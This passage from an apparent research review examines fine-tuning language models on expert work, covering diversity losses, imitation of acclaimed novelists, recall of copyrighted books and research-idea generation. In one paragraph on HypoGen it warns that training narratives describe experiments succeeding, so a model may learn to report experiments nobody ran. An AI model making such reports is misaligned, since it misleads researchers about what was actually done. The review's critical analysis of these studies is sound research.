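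*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several date-limited models by how many bits they need to encode each byte of text from before and after their cut-offs. A model trained on later text should need fewer bits to encode it. The 1913 model needs 30% more bits for later text than for earlier text, and talkie needs 41% more. Talkie's increase is larger even though later information is known to have leaked into its training data, so this check can't detect a few stray facts, which could be enough to give away a discovery.

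The failures are also hard to interpret. These models are small and trained on little text by current standards, and much of that text is badly transcribed. In one of Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones. They also trained a model with the same design as talkie on modern web text, and it did better than talkie on standard tests even after they removed questions that would be unfair to a reader in 1930. If a model trained only on text up to 1911 produced general relativity, that would be strong evidence that models can produce new results, but if it failed, the model might just be weak.

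### What a formal proof settles

In mathematics, a program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, accepting it only if every step follows from the rules. This removes most of the doubt about whether an argument that looks new is a hallucination. People still need to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, since a missing condition can make a hard problem easy.

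A proof checker such as Lean would accept a proof copied from a 1960s journal as readily as a new one, because it has no record of who proved what. The AI solution to Erdős problem 728 came with a Lean proof but still needed a literature search to check whether it was new. Most other fields lack an equally decisive test even for correctness. An experimental claim needs an experiment, and there is no agreed procedure for verifying a novel.

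### What a test of fine-tuning has to control for

If a model fine-tuned on 500 excellent papers proves a theorem that nobody can find in the literature, the team that trained it has to rule out that the base model could also have proved it before crediting the papers. The team should test both models on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts, and the attempts should be of similar length. Each model should also run at its own best temperature, because otherwise a difference in settings could be mistaken for a difference in ability.

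A second comparison should use a model fine-tuned on 500 ordinary papers from the same field, with the same layout and length as the excellent ones. If it does as well as the model trained on excellent papers, the gain came from practice with the subject or format rather than from the quality of the papers. A third model, trained on the conclusions of the excellent papers without their arguments, could help show whether the reasoning made a difference.

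The search for copying has to check both the fine-tuning examples and the original training text for paraphrases as well as exact matches. This is possible only when the training data is open, which rules out most of the strongest models. For closed models, the next best option is to test them on a problem that nobody has solved. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls this the strongest kind of evidence, and asks researchers to record the question, the information available, the system's settings and the human contributions before they know the result. The people judging quality and priority should not know which model produced which answer.

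The team also has to report every attempt, because discoveries are rare enough for luck to matter. If the fine-tuned and base models are equally capable and make two discoveries between them in equal numbers of attempts, there is a one in four chance that both come from the fine-tuned model. With five discoveries, the chance that all come from the fine-tuned model falls to about 3%.

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date could meet many of these conditions at once. Researchers could take a model with a 1930 cutoff, fine-tune one copy on the best physics papers of the 1920s and another on average ones, then test both on problems that physicists solved in the 1930s. Both copies would probably fail at present, because the best model of this kind can barely write one line of Python.

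## Does fine-tuning make a model's outputs more alike?

Diversity, meaning how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, has to be measured separately from copying. Tests for copying compare a model's writing with existing text, so a model that gave the same original poem to everyone who asked for one would pass. A model that recited a different classic each time would give diverse answers, but none of them would be original.

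Fine-tuning can make a model's outputs more original but less diverse. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on a few hundred examples that share a style rare on the web. Its answers all move toward that style, so they match less of the pretraining text but resemble one another more.

This matters for discovery because a search needs varied attempts. As the pass@k comparisons showed, a model can do well on one try and still fall behind over hundreds of attempts if it keeps trying the same thing.

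### What one answer per prompt teaches

Given a prompt for a joke about coffee, a base model might assign ten equally good jokes a probability of just under 10% each, with a little left over for bad ones. If the fine-tuning set contains one of the ten, the loss for this prompt is lowest when that joke has a probability of 100%, which leaves nothing for the other nine.

A single training step already pushes in this direction. The model computes a score for each candidate and turns the scores into probabilities. If we treat each joke as one choice, training changes the score s of candidate j by an amount proportional to

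$$\Delta s_j \propto q_j - p_j$$

where p is the candidate's current probability and q is 1 for the joke in the example and 0 for every other joke. The example's score gets a push of about 0.9 upwards, and each of the other good jokes gets a push of about 0.1 downwards. A bad joke with a probability of 0.1% gets a downward push of only 0.001. The good alternatives therefore lose more than the bad joke does, because the size of the push depends on how probable a joke was and takes no account of how funny it is.

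Other examples can offset this. If the training set has many prompts about drinks, each with a different joke, the model may learn that several jokes suit any of them. The risk is greatest when there are few examples and the model is trained on them many times.

### Six models before and after

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with machine-written answers. They sampled ten responses to each test prompt and scored the overlap in words and phrases from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more overlap. Fine-tuning raised the score of Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model from 11.4 to 22.5 on story endings and from 12.7 to 44.5 on short requests. The other models' scores also rose, except for one result for Qwen-3-8B, which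 its developer had already trained well beyond the base stage.

Fine-tuning made the Mistral model's story endings less varied, but it also raised their quality score from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5, as rated by a model acting as judge. Some of the lost variety was therefore probably incoherent text. A measure of shared words can't distinguish the loss of incoherent text from the loss of good alternatives.

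Klypa and Cherednichenko think the narrowing has two causes: the model ignores rare patterns in the fine-tuning examples, and it forgets some of the variety it learned in its original training. They designed a replacement for the usual loss, called TOFU (for "tempered focal"), to counter both. For each token in an example, it is

$$L = -\,g(p)\,\beta \log p_\beta, \qquad g(p) = (1-p)^3 - 3p(1-p)^2 \ln p$$

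Here p is the model's probability for the example's token, and p_β is the probability that token would have at a temperature of β, which is set to 0.8. The weight g(p) emphasizes rare patterns by concentrating training on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A token at 90% probability counts for only 0.4% of its usual weight, while one at 10% counts for 129%.

The lower temperature reduces forgetting. If the example's word has a probability of 80% and one alternative has 20%, a temperature of 0.8 changes these to about 85% and 15%. Before weighting, the push towards the example's word is then 0.15 instead of 0.20. Training therefore pushes the model less towards certainty, and the alternative keeps more of its probability.

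The two researchers also used NoveltyBench, a test whose 100 hand-picked prompts each have many good answers. Its Distinct score runs from 1, when all ten responses amount to the same answer, to 10, when they all differ. Its Utility score, also out of 10, rates how useful they are. After training on Alpaca, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Distinct, usual loss | Distinct, TOFU | Utility, usual loss | Utility, TOFU |
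|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 6.6 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Pythia-12B | 7.7 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.5 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 5.8 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

TOFU gave between one and two more distinct answers out of ten at about the same usefulness. Another loss designed for variety raised Distinct above 9 for every model, but Utility fell to 1.3 or less, so most of those answers were useless. The table has no scores for the base models, so the evidence that fine-tuning narrowed them comes from the word-overlap measure. Every model ran at a temperature of 1 in the writing tests, and a higher temperature might have given the ordinary models some of this gain.

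In mathematics, the extra variety helped the models find answers. On one set of 272 problems, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with TOFU solved 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 30.9% for a model trained with the usual loss. Its average attempt was slightly less likely to be right (14.7% against 15.1%). The comparison is not exact, because the TOFU model ran at a temperature of 0.3 and the other at 1.

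### Too few examples

Klypa and Cherednichenko call the loss of diversity an inherent characteristic of standard fine-tuning. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) disagree in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, arguing that a fine-tuned model should be compared with the people whose answers it is learning, rather than with the model before training. Alpaca's answers, for example, came from a language model. If they were less varied than a base model's writing, a model that imitated them perfectly would have to become less varied too.

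Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, which they call the collision probability. For ten equally likely jokes it is 10%. If a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in n examples, its collision probability is on average

$$C + \frac{1-C}{n}$$

where C is the value for the people who supplied them. For the ten jokes, this gives:

| Examples for the prompt | Chance that two answers match | Equivalent number of equally likely jokes |
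|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9% | 9.2 |

Even ten examples leave the model with about half the range, because some jokes appear twice and others not at all. The narrowing disappears as the number of examples grows. A real model can keep more of the range than the table shows, because it also learns from similar prompts. Its outputs can also be too varied if they were more varied than people's before fine-tuning.

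The team tested this on four models with two to four billion parameters. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models initially gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people from the same demographic groups. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human rate on every survey. On programming problems, two models initially wrote more varied programs than people do and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level of variety.

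Small training sets sometimes made models repeat themselves more. Early in training, the model that had started closest to the human level on the surveys repeated itself 2.2 times as often as people did on one survey, though it later recovered. Training on a few hundred expert works could leave a model at that early stage.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability is at most the square root of the model's excess loss, which is how far its loss is above the lowest achievable. For a survey answer, an excess of 0.01 limits the gap to 10 percentage points. For a 500-token page of a novel, an excess of 0.01 per token adds up to 5, whose square root is about 2.2. The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1 anyway, so the proof doesn't limit the gap for a whole page. Their surveys and programming problems also had many people's answers to each question, whereas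 a novel is usually the only answer to its prompt.

### Raters prefer the familiar

Preference training makes a model's outputs more alike for another reason. In this training, people compare or rate answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they like. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposed that people favour familiar text even when it is no better. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to rate as more helpful the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. Some of this may reflect a preference for clearer writing, which can also be more probable.

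If raters have such a taste, the best model by their ratings gives an answer y to a prompt x a probability of

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where r is the answer's real quality, α is the weight raters give to familiarity, and β (unrelated to the one in TOFU) sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its base version. Among equally good answers, the second factor is the same for all, and the first works like a lower temperature. With α equal to β, it squares the probabilities, so a joke that the base model told three times as often as another becomes nine times as common.

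Skobelev and colleagues point out that more data would not fix this, because the preference for familiar text is in the ratings themselves. Collecting more ratings only measures that preference more precisely, whereas a larger sample of expert work shows more accurately how experts vary.

Studies disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training reduces output diversity more. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports on two versions of a model. In one, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, which the paper attributes to similar answers from two teacher models. In the other, it removed 38%, and the sharpest fall came with preference training. The choice of training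 examples probably explains much of the disagreement. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Different models also give similar answers. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) cites *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that answers from models trained to follow human wishes fall into similar clusters, whatever the model's size. Someone who wants a second opinion may therefore gain little from asking another chatbot, and a vote among several models won't remove the errors they share.

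Raising the temperature can't always restore the range of outputs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice among options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some questions, the most likely option was over a million times as likely as the others. At a temperature of 2, it would still be over a thousand times as likely.

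The model can often still give the missing answers, though, when asked for several at once. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for five answers with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), this method did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or slightly worse.

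### Fine-tuning for variety

Sahu and colleagues tried to restore the base model's range to a finished chatbot. Their method, CreativeInstruct, first has two versions of a model write texts together: the base version and a later one that its developer trained to follow instructions. The later version supplies punctuation and words that are nearly certain, and the base version supplies words where many continuations are plausible. The researchers put markers around the base version's passages and then fine-tuned the later version on 12,000 of these texts, three for each of 4,000 prompts. The resulting model inserts the markers itself and writes more freely between them.

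With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average difference in plot between stories rose from 0.37 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means identical plots. Across the tests with human judges, the new model's stories were rated more creative than the original's in 70.3% of comparisons. The Llama model's stories became less relevant to the prompt, falling from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5, although an automatic score for writing quality rose. For the strongest model in the study, Qwen3 32B, that writing score fell from 7.39 to 6.32 out of 10, and the plots became hardly more varied. This may be partly because its training texts had to come from an older model.

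In 2025, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues proposed another method, which gives a good answer more weight in training if it differs from the other answers to the same prompt. This requires several answers to each prompt and some way to tell which are good. The TOFU loss, by contrast, gives extra weight to any unlikely word, whether or not it belongs to a good answer. *PRISM* (2026) focuses on variety in reasoning and reports that teaching a model several correct approaches kept its attempts varied during later reinforcement learning in mathematics and code.

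Training a model on varied answers to one kind of question doesn't reliably make its outputs more varied on other tasks. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on questions from the American game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. The data gave the percentage of 100 people who chose each answer, and the model learned to match those percentages. On new, similar questions, its range of answers moved closer to the human range. Jo then asked it for a short story and a joke, 100 times each. About a third of the stories broke off early, and more stories were about a girl in a village than before fine-tuning. The jokes were more varied, but the model usually stopped before the punchline.

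The likely reason is that *Family Feud* answers are only a few words long, so the model had learned to stop early as well as to vary its output. This comes from an informal reading of one very small model's output. Still, the jokes would have looked like an improvement if judged only by a diversity score.

### One master or many

A model fine-tuned on a single novelist can at best learn that novelist's range. Her books might rid it of stock phrases, but everyone who used the model would get her habits instead. Examples from many novelists offer a wider range, but with fewer pages from each. If the prompts don't say who wrote what, the model may also blend the writers, and a low temperature would then favour whatever most of them have in common. Naming the writer in each prompt could keep their styles separate, so that a user could choose one or pick at random.

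A team with money for 1,000 expert answers could buy one answer to each of 1,000 prompts or five to each of 200. Buying one per prompt covers more subjects, while buying five shows the model directly that a prompt can have several good answers, provided the five differ, which is more likely if five people write them independently. None of these experiments compares the two choices on expert work at equal cost. Judging from the table of jokes, a second and third answer probably add the most when the model has few other examples of the range of good answers, as with an unusual kind of prompt. In either case, fewer passes through the examples should help keep the outputs varied.

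Existing work rarely includes many solutions to the same problem. A theorem in a recent research paper usually has only one proof, although mathematicians have published hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras' theorem.

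## What happened when models were fine-tuned on acclaimed authors?

A novelist's collected books give a model thousands of examples of how she handled a scene, but only one version of each. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how much a model can learn from such examples by fine-tuning 30 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on the books of one living author, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood. Trained writers clearly preferred human imitations of acclaimed authors to those by ordinary chatbots, but they preferred the fine-tuned models' imitations to the human ones.

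### How the contest worked

The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes. The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors and had three writers imitate each one in an excerpt of up to 450 words. Each brief contained 20 sample passages, notes on the author's style, and a detailed description of what happens in another passage from the author's books. The writers then wrote their own version of that passage. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline.

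The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same brief without training them further, and paired each of the 150 human excerpts with one from a chatbot. They trained each fine-tuned model to write its author's passages from descriptions of the content, leaving out the passage used in the contest. Each fine-tuned model supplied one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for that author, making 90 pairs.

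Readers compared the two texts in each pair without knowing where either came from. To judge quality, they picked the better-written one. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and picked the text closer to it in voice. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, but never their own work. About 20 general readers, from a group of 516 people with college degrees, also judged each pair.

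### What the odds ratios mean

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance has odds of 3. Here the ratio divides the odds that readers pick the AI text by the odds that they pick the human one. If they pick the AI text with probability p, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

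A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human text. Because of the square, the ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. The trained writers' ratio of 8.16 for style means that they picked the AI text 74% of the time, which is about three times as often as the human text and not eight times. The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuning, and those for prompting follow from the formula:

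| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompting | AI text chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuning | AI text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The trained writers' preference on style reversed by a large margin. Their preference on quality was much weaker, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.02 for the odds ratio, which corresponds to 52% to 63% of choices.

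Even that interval may be too narrow, because it accounts for differences between readers but not for which texts they happened to read, and there were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts. The trained writers agreed with one another fairly well on quality (0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the AI text won only 58% of their votes. They must have largely agreed that the AI text was better in some pairs and worse in others, so a second excerpt from each model could have changed the total noticeably.

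The AI text won more than half the votes on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and on style for 29. But general readers cast 63 of the 72 votes on each question for each author, so these counts mostly reflect their taste. These readers also agreed very little with one another, with an agreement score of 0.12 on quality.

### Two papers, one experiment

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that expert judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. This is almost certainly the same experiment rather than a second confirmation. Both papers have 28 writers who also acted as judges, the same number of acclaimed authors and the same two conditions, and they list the same later prizes and book contracts for the writers. The only clear difference is the number of general readers,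 which is 131 in the 2026 paper.

The percentages are slightly higher than those in the table, perhaps because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the majority verdict on each pair. If three readers choose independently and each picks the AI text 58% of the time, the AI text wins a majority in 62% of pairs. By the same calculation, a 73.5% preference for human text becomes a majority in about 83% of pairs. Whatever the reason for the difference, the expert result should be counted only once.

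The 2026 paper also gives the judges' reasons. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the characters' inner lives. Many of the 21 writers interviewed after learning which texts came from AI said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

### Losing the chatbot's voice

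Fine-tuning changed the writing largely by removing habits that mark a text as a chatbot's. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30), and none of the human ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

Among excerpts from prompted models, the trained writers less often liked those that Pangram, an AI detector, rated as more machine-like. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. For example, one prompted excerpt compared a character's next few weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and two of its three expert readers criticized the image.

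Fine-tuning could therefore have raised quality mainly by removing faults. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test a model fine-tuned on unremarkable human prose, so they can't show that the books had to be acclaimed. Training on competent journalism might also have removed the noodle. But it would hardly have taught the model to mix Spanish, English and slang as Junot Díaz does, so the gain in style probably depended on the particular author.

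Readers' preference for the AI text showed almost no relation to the amount of an author's work used for training. Tony Tulathimutte had written only two books, while Haruki Murakami's training set contained 22. This fits the mixture account, in which a few examples are enough to pick out a kind of author the base model has already learned.

But the comparison is a weak test of that account. It used only one excerpt per author, and some styles are easier to imitate than others. The researchers also trained three times on most collections but only once on those of Murakami, Atwood, Rushdie and Kazuo Ishiguro, who had more or longer books, so the amount of training varied less between authors than the amount of text did.

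The researchers also used ordinary GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward or illogical phrases in the fine-tuned excerpts, and generated a new excerpt when one left out part of the brief. They describe no such editing of the human excerpts, and at least one of those went to readers with the word "fanatasizing" in it. Small corrections could matter because the trained writers' preference on quality was only 58%.

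### How much of the writing was new?

The excerpts were new for the model. GPT-4o's usual tone is polite and safe, but the copy trained on Tulathimutte's writing used a rude, nervous, funny voice full of internet slang. All three expert readers preferred its excerpt to the human version.

The fine-tuned model did not invent the story in that excerpt, in which a man spends ages on an email telling everyone he is gay, dreads the replies, and is disappointed to get little more than heart emojis. The human writer's version, the prompted version and the fine-tuned version all include the emojis and a period called the "Year of Damp Feet", so these details evidently came from the brief. The fine-tuned model supplied the wording and many smaller inventions, such as the man's fear of ending up as a "candle-hoarding Toronto shut-in". Writers need that kind of invention in every paragraph, but Tulathimutte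 also had to think of the man, the email and the disappointment.

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers about quality and style, but not about originality. The style question favored closeness to existing work, since the ideal passage would be indistinguishable from the author's own writing. Readers also didn't compare the quality of the AI text with that of the author's own passage. The study shows that a fine-tuned model can beat trained writers at imitating an author on request, but not that it writes as well as Han Kang.

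To check for copying, the researchers compared each generated excerpt with the author's original passage using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.23, which they interpreted as minimal overlap. They also searched all of the author's books for phrases that matched the excerpt. The median share of words in matching phrases was 3.6%. Five excerpts had no matches, and Ishiguro's had the highest share at 10.2%, or 20 words in four phrases.

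Some of the matching words also appeared in the brief, so the true amount of copying may be lower. But the Colson Whitehead excerpt contained 30 matching words in two phrases, so at least one was 15 words or longer. The figures are also low partly because the researchers replaced any excerpt that repeated the original passage word for word. They say this was rare but don't give a number. The phrase search looked only for exact matches, so it would miss paraphrases, and it covered only the books of the author the model was imitating.

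### Training on Murakami, reciting everyone else

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues, including Chakrabarty and Ginsburg, fine-tuned three commercial-scale models on Murakami's books alone. The models then reproduced long passages by writers with no connection to him, so checking for copying from only one author's books leaves a serious gap.

The team measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five consecutive words matching the model's output. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 49% across 51 books by 32 other authors, compared with about 7% across the full set of 81 test books before fine-tuning. Coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* reached 92% after fine-tuning.

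When the team trained on an author's other books and tested on one left out, average coverage was lower, at 35%. This is probably because those test books were less popular, since books with more Goodreads ratings tended to have higher coverage.

Liu and colleagues tried other training sets to find out what in the fine-tuning text caused the recall, testing the models on Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, had about the same effect as Murakami's. Synthetic stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages.

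The team concludes that fine-tuning leads models to reproduce memorised books when the fine-tuning text was already in their original training data. That may well be right, but the synthetic stories differ from literary novels in style as well as in being absent from that data. Fine-tuning on human novels published after the models' original training ended would help separate the two explanations, as would testing on more than one book.

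Comparing versions of one model gives stronger evidence that the text was already in the model before fine-tuning. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both as a base model and as a chatbot. The base model's coverage reached 92%, while the chatbot's was between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the chatbot on Murakami raised its coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so the chatbot training had hidden the books without removing them.

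On the mixture account, training on Murakami seems to have given more weight to published novelists in general and less to the helpful assistant. The same shift might explain part of the improvement in the imitation contest, since a model that stops writing like an assistant loses the assistant's clichés as well as its tendency to avoid quoting.

In the fine-tuned GPT-4o's output, about 40% of the copied runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one requested. One passage from Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different requests. A writer who asked for a new scene in Rushdie's style could therefore get some sentences he had already published.

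### Why a model can do both

The median overlap of 3.6% in the imitation contest and the average coverage of 49% measure different things. Overlap describes a single excerpt. Coverage pools 100 outputs for every passage in a book and counts a word if any of them reproduced it. As with pass@k, small chances add up over many attempts. If each output had only a 0.7% chance of reproducing a given word as part of a matching run, the chance that at least one of 100 outputs did so would be about 50%. A model could therefore cover half a book even if almost every output consisted mostly of new wording. Real chances are much less even, because some famous passages recur often while others never appear.

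Most of the matching runs were also short. In the tests of Murakami-trained models, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of them, or roughly 3% of the text of an average book, were in runs of 50 or more. *Coraline* was an extreme case, with runs of 50 words or more in GPT-4o's output covering 69% of the book. The imitation contest used mainly literary fiction and memoir, and its organisers had discarded any excerpts that recited the original passage.

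The recall results still leave open the possibility that GPT-4o partly reproduced the test passages from memory. The organisers kept each test passage out of the fine-tuning set, but they couldn't remove it from GPT-4o's original training, which probably included many of these books. The fine-tuning set could also include the rest of the book. A version of the real passage with most of the words changed would pass a check for exact copying, and it would also do well with readers comparing it with the original. Using passages that the authors had not yet published would remove this doubt.

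### A hundred expert explanations

In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) tried to supply the reasoning that finished novels leave out. They recorded conversations in which a questioner pressed a fiction expert to explain judgments about stories, turned the conversations into about 100 written chains of reasoning, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter base model on them.

One test used 20 pairs of options for a turn in a story, each with one good option and one bad one. It measured how much more the story's requirements raised the model's probability for the good option than for the bad one. The average difference grew from 14.4 before fine-tuning to 23.9 after it. On 20 pairs about factual matters, the difference did not change significantly.

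The literary result has a one-sided p-value of 0.041, meaning that training with no real effect would give a result at least this strong about 4% of the time. But Zou and Xu ran the test at seven points during training, only two of which gave p-values below 0.05, and chose the one to report partly by its p-value. If the seven tests were independent, training with no effect would have about a 25% chance of producing at least one p-value this low. The tests were closely related, so the real chance is between 4% and 25%. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that training made the model worse, would give a p-value of about 0.08 even at the chosen point.

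In another measurement, however, Zou and Xu found that fine-tuning made the model less likely to write what published writers had written. They tested it on 20 passages of fiction published after the base model's training data ended. The average log-probability per token of the real continuations fell from −2.89 to −3.70. It also fell for news and popular science, though slightly less. Zou and Xu attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's output, and say that it can happen while the model gets better at telling good options from bad.

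That explanation is possible, but it fits poorly with their claim that better judgment must lead to better writing because a language model uses the same probabilities for both. They did not have the model write stories for readers to judge. They say that with so small a model and so few examples, it would have been hard to tell better judgment from an imitation of the expert's way of talking.

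## What happened when models were fine-tuned on research papers and expert judgments?

Science offers a firmer test of fine-tuning on expert work than fiction does, because researchers can try out an idea and see whether it works. Some teams have trained models on published papers to propose ideas, and others have trained them on experts' verdicts to judge ideas. So far, the models trained to judge ideas show much clearer gains over ordinary models than those trained to propose them.

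### From a problem to an idea

In *SCIMON*, Wang, Downey and colleagues (2024) trained models to suggest ideas for solving problems. They collected 67,408 papers on language technology and used a program to separate the background sentences in each abstract from the sentences about what the researchers did. The model received the background and a "seed term", such as "knowledge acquisition", and learned to write the sentence containing the paper's idea. The seed term came from that sentence, so the model always had a hint about the idea. The team trained on papers from before 2021 and tested on papers from 2022.

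Six volunteers with graduate training in the field rated ideas for 50 problems. They called an idea helpful if it was relevant, clear, reasonable and different enough from the background text.

| Model | Ideas rated helpful |
|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 22% |
| T5, fine-tuned with related ideas and a penalty for copying | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 with a few examples in the prompt | 33% |
| GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt | 73% |

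T5 is much smaller than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and with some help it beat GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 did far better without any fine-tuning on the papers, although its longer answers may have impressed the raters. The fine-tuned T5 models beat both GPT models on automatic measures of similarity to the published idea, partly because they had learned the stock phrasing of abstracts.

The raters also compared GPT-4's ideas with those in the real papers, and found the real idea significantly more novel and technically detailed in 85% of comparisons. In the rest, the published sentence was too unclear to tell. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare its ideas with similar published ones and revise any that were too close. This made just over half of the revised ideas more novel, but often by adding fashionable components, as in "Dynamic Syntax-Aware Graph Fusion Networks". Results were better in a small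 biochemistry trial, where two experts rated 80% of one fine-tuned model's ideas helpful and preferred 45% of them to the published idea.

In *Sparks of Science*, O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) tried to include in their training data the reasoning that finished papers leave out. Their data set, HypoGen, covers 5,478 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences. For each paper, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the conventional assumption, the new idea that challenged it, and a first-person account of how a scientist might have got from one to the other. The team fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter Llama models on these records. They gave the models only the conventional assumption from each of 50 newer papers and had them write the new idea and the account.

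The reasoning in HypoGen always reaches the right idea, as do the explanations that Cetin and colleagues generated from known solutions. The HypoGen reasoning can also go on to describe results. In the HypoGen team's machine translation example, the narrator describes training the system and confirming that it performs well on new sentences. A model that learns from such accounts may learn to report successful experiments that nobody has run.

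Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the judge, chose the fine-tuned models' proposals over the same models' proposals without fine-tuning in 86% to 92% of comparisons. The gain came from feasibility. On novelty, the judge chose the models without fine-tuning 54% to 86% of the time, although the paper's abstract says that fine-tuning improved novelty. The judge also chose the human ideas overall in more than 80% of comparisons. The fine-tuned models' ideas were also more alike, with an index of distinctness falling from 0.67 to 0.63 for one model and from 0.71 to 0.63 for the other.

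One of the researchers compared about 20 pairs for each model without knowing which text was which, and disagreed with the judge about novelty, the question that matters most here. The researcher found the fine-tuned version more novel in 95% of pairs for one model. For the other model, the fine-tuned version won 48% of pairs and the untuned version won 43%. This is the only human evidence, and it comes from a single person with a stake in the project.

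### What a language-model judge can establish

A language model can apply the same instructions to thousands of ideas and point out an earlier paper that it has read or can find. Its judgment that one idea is more novel than another is weaker evidence, since the idea it prefers may only use unfamiliar wording. O'Neill and colleagues repeated their comparisons with o3-mini and got similar results, but two models can agree because they learned from similar text. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviewers do.

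*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest check of such judges against scientists. The researchers contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each preprint, language models proposed hypotheses from a description of the problem that left out the scientists' own hypotheses. 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses about their own research problems for novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true.

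Three language models rated the same hypotheses, and their scores had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' scores on each of these qualities. When a scientist had rated one idea as more novel than another, even the most successful model, which could search the web, agreed only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models tended to give almost everything a middling score. All three date from 2025, so newer models may do better, but a team that relies on one should first compare its scores with those of experts.

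### Carrying the ideas out

Experts' ratings of an idea can also be misleading. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked specialists in language technology to rate research proposals without knowing whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them. The specialists rated the AI proposals as significantly more novel. Nobody had fine-tuned this model on research papers, so researchers who claim a benefit from fine-tuning need to show an improvement over it.

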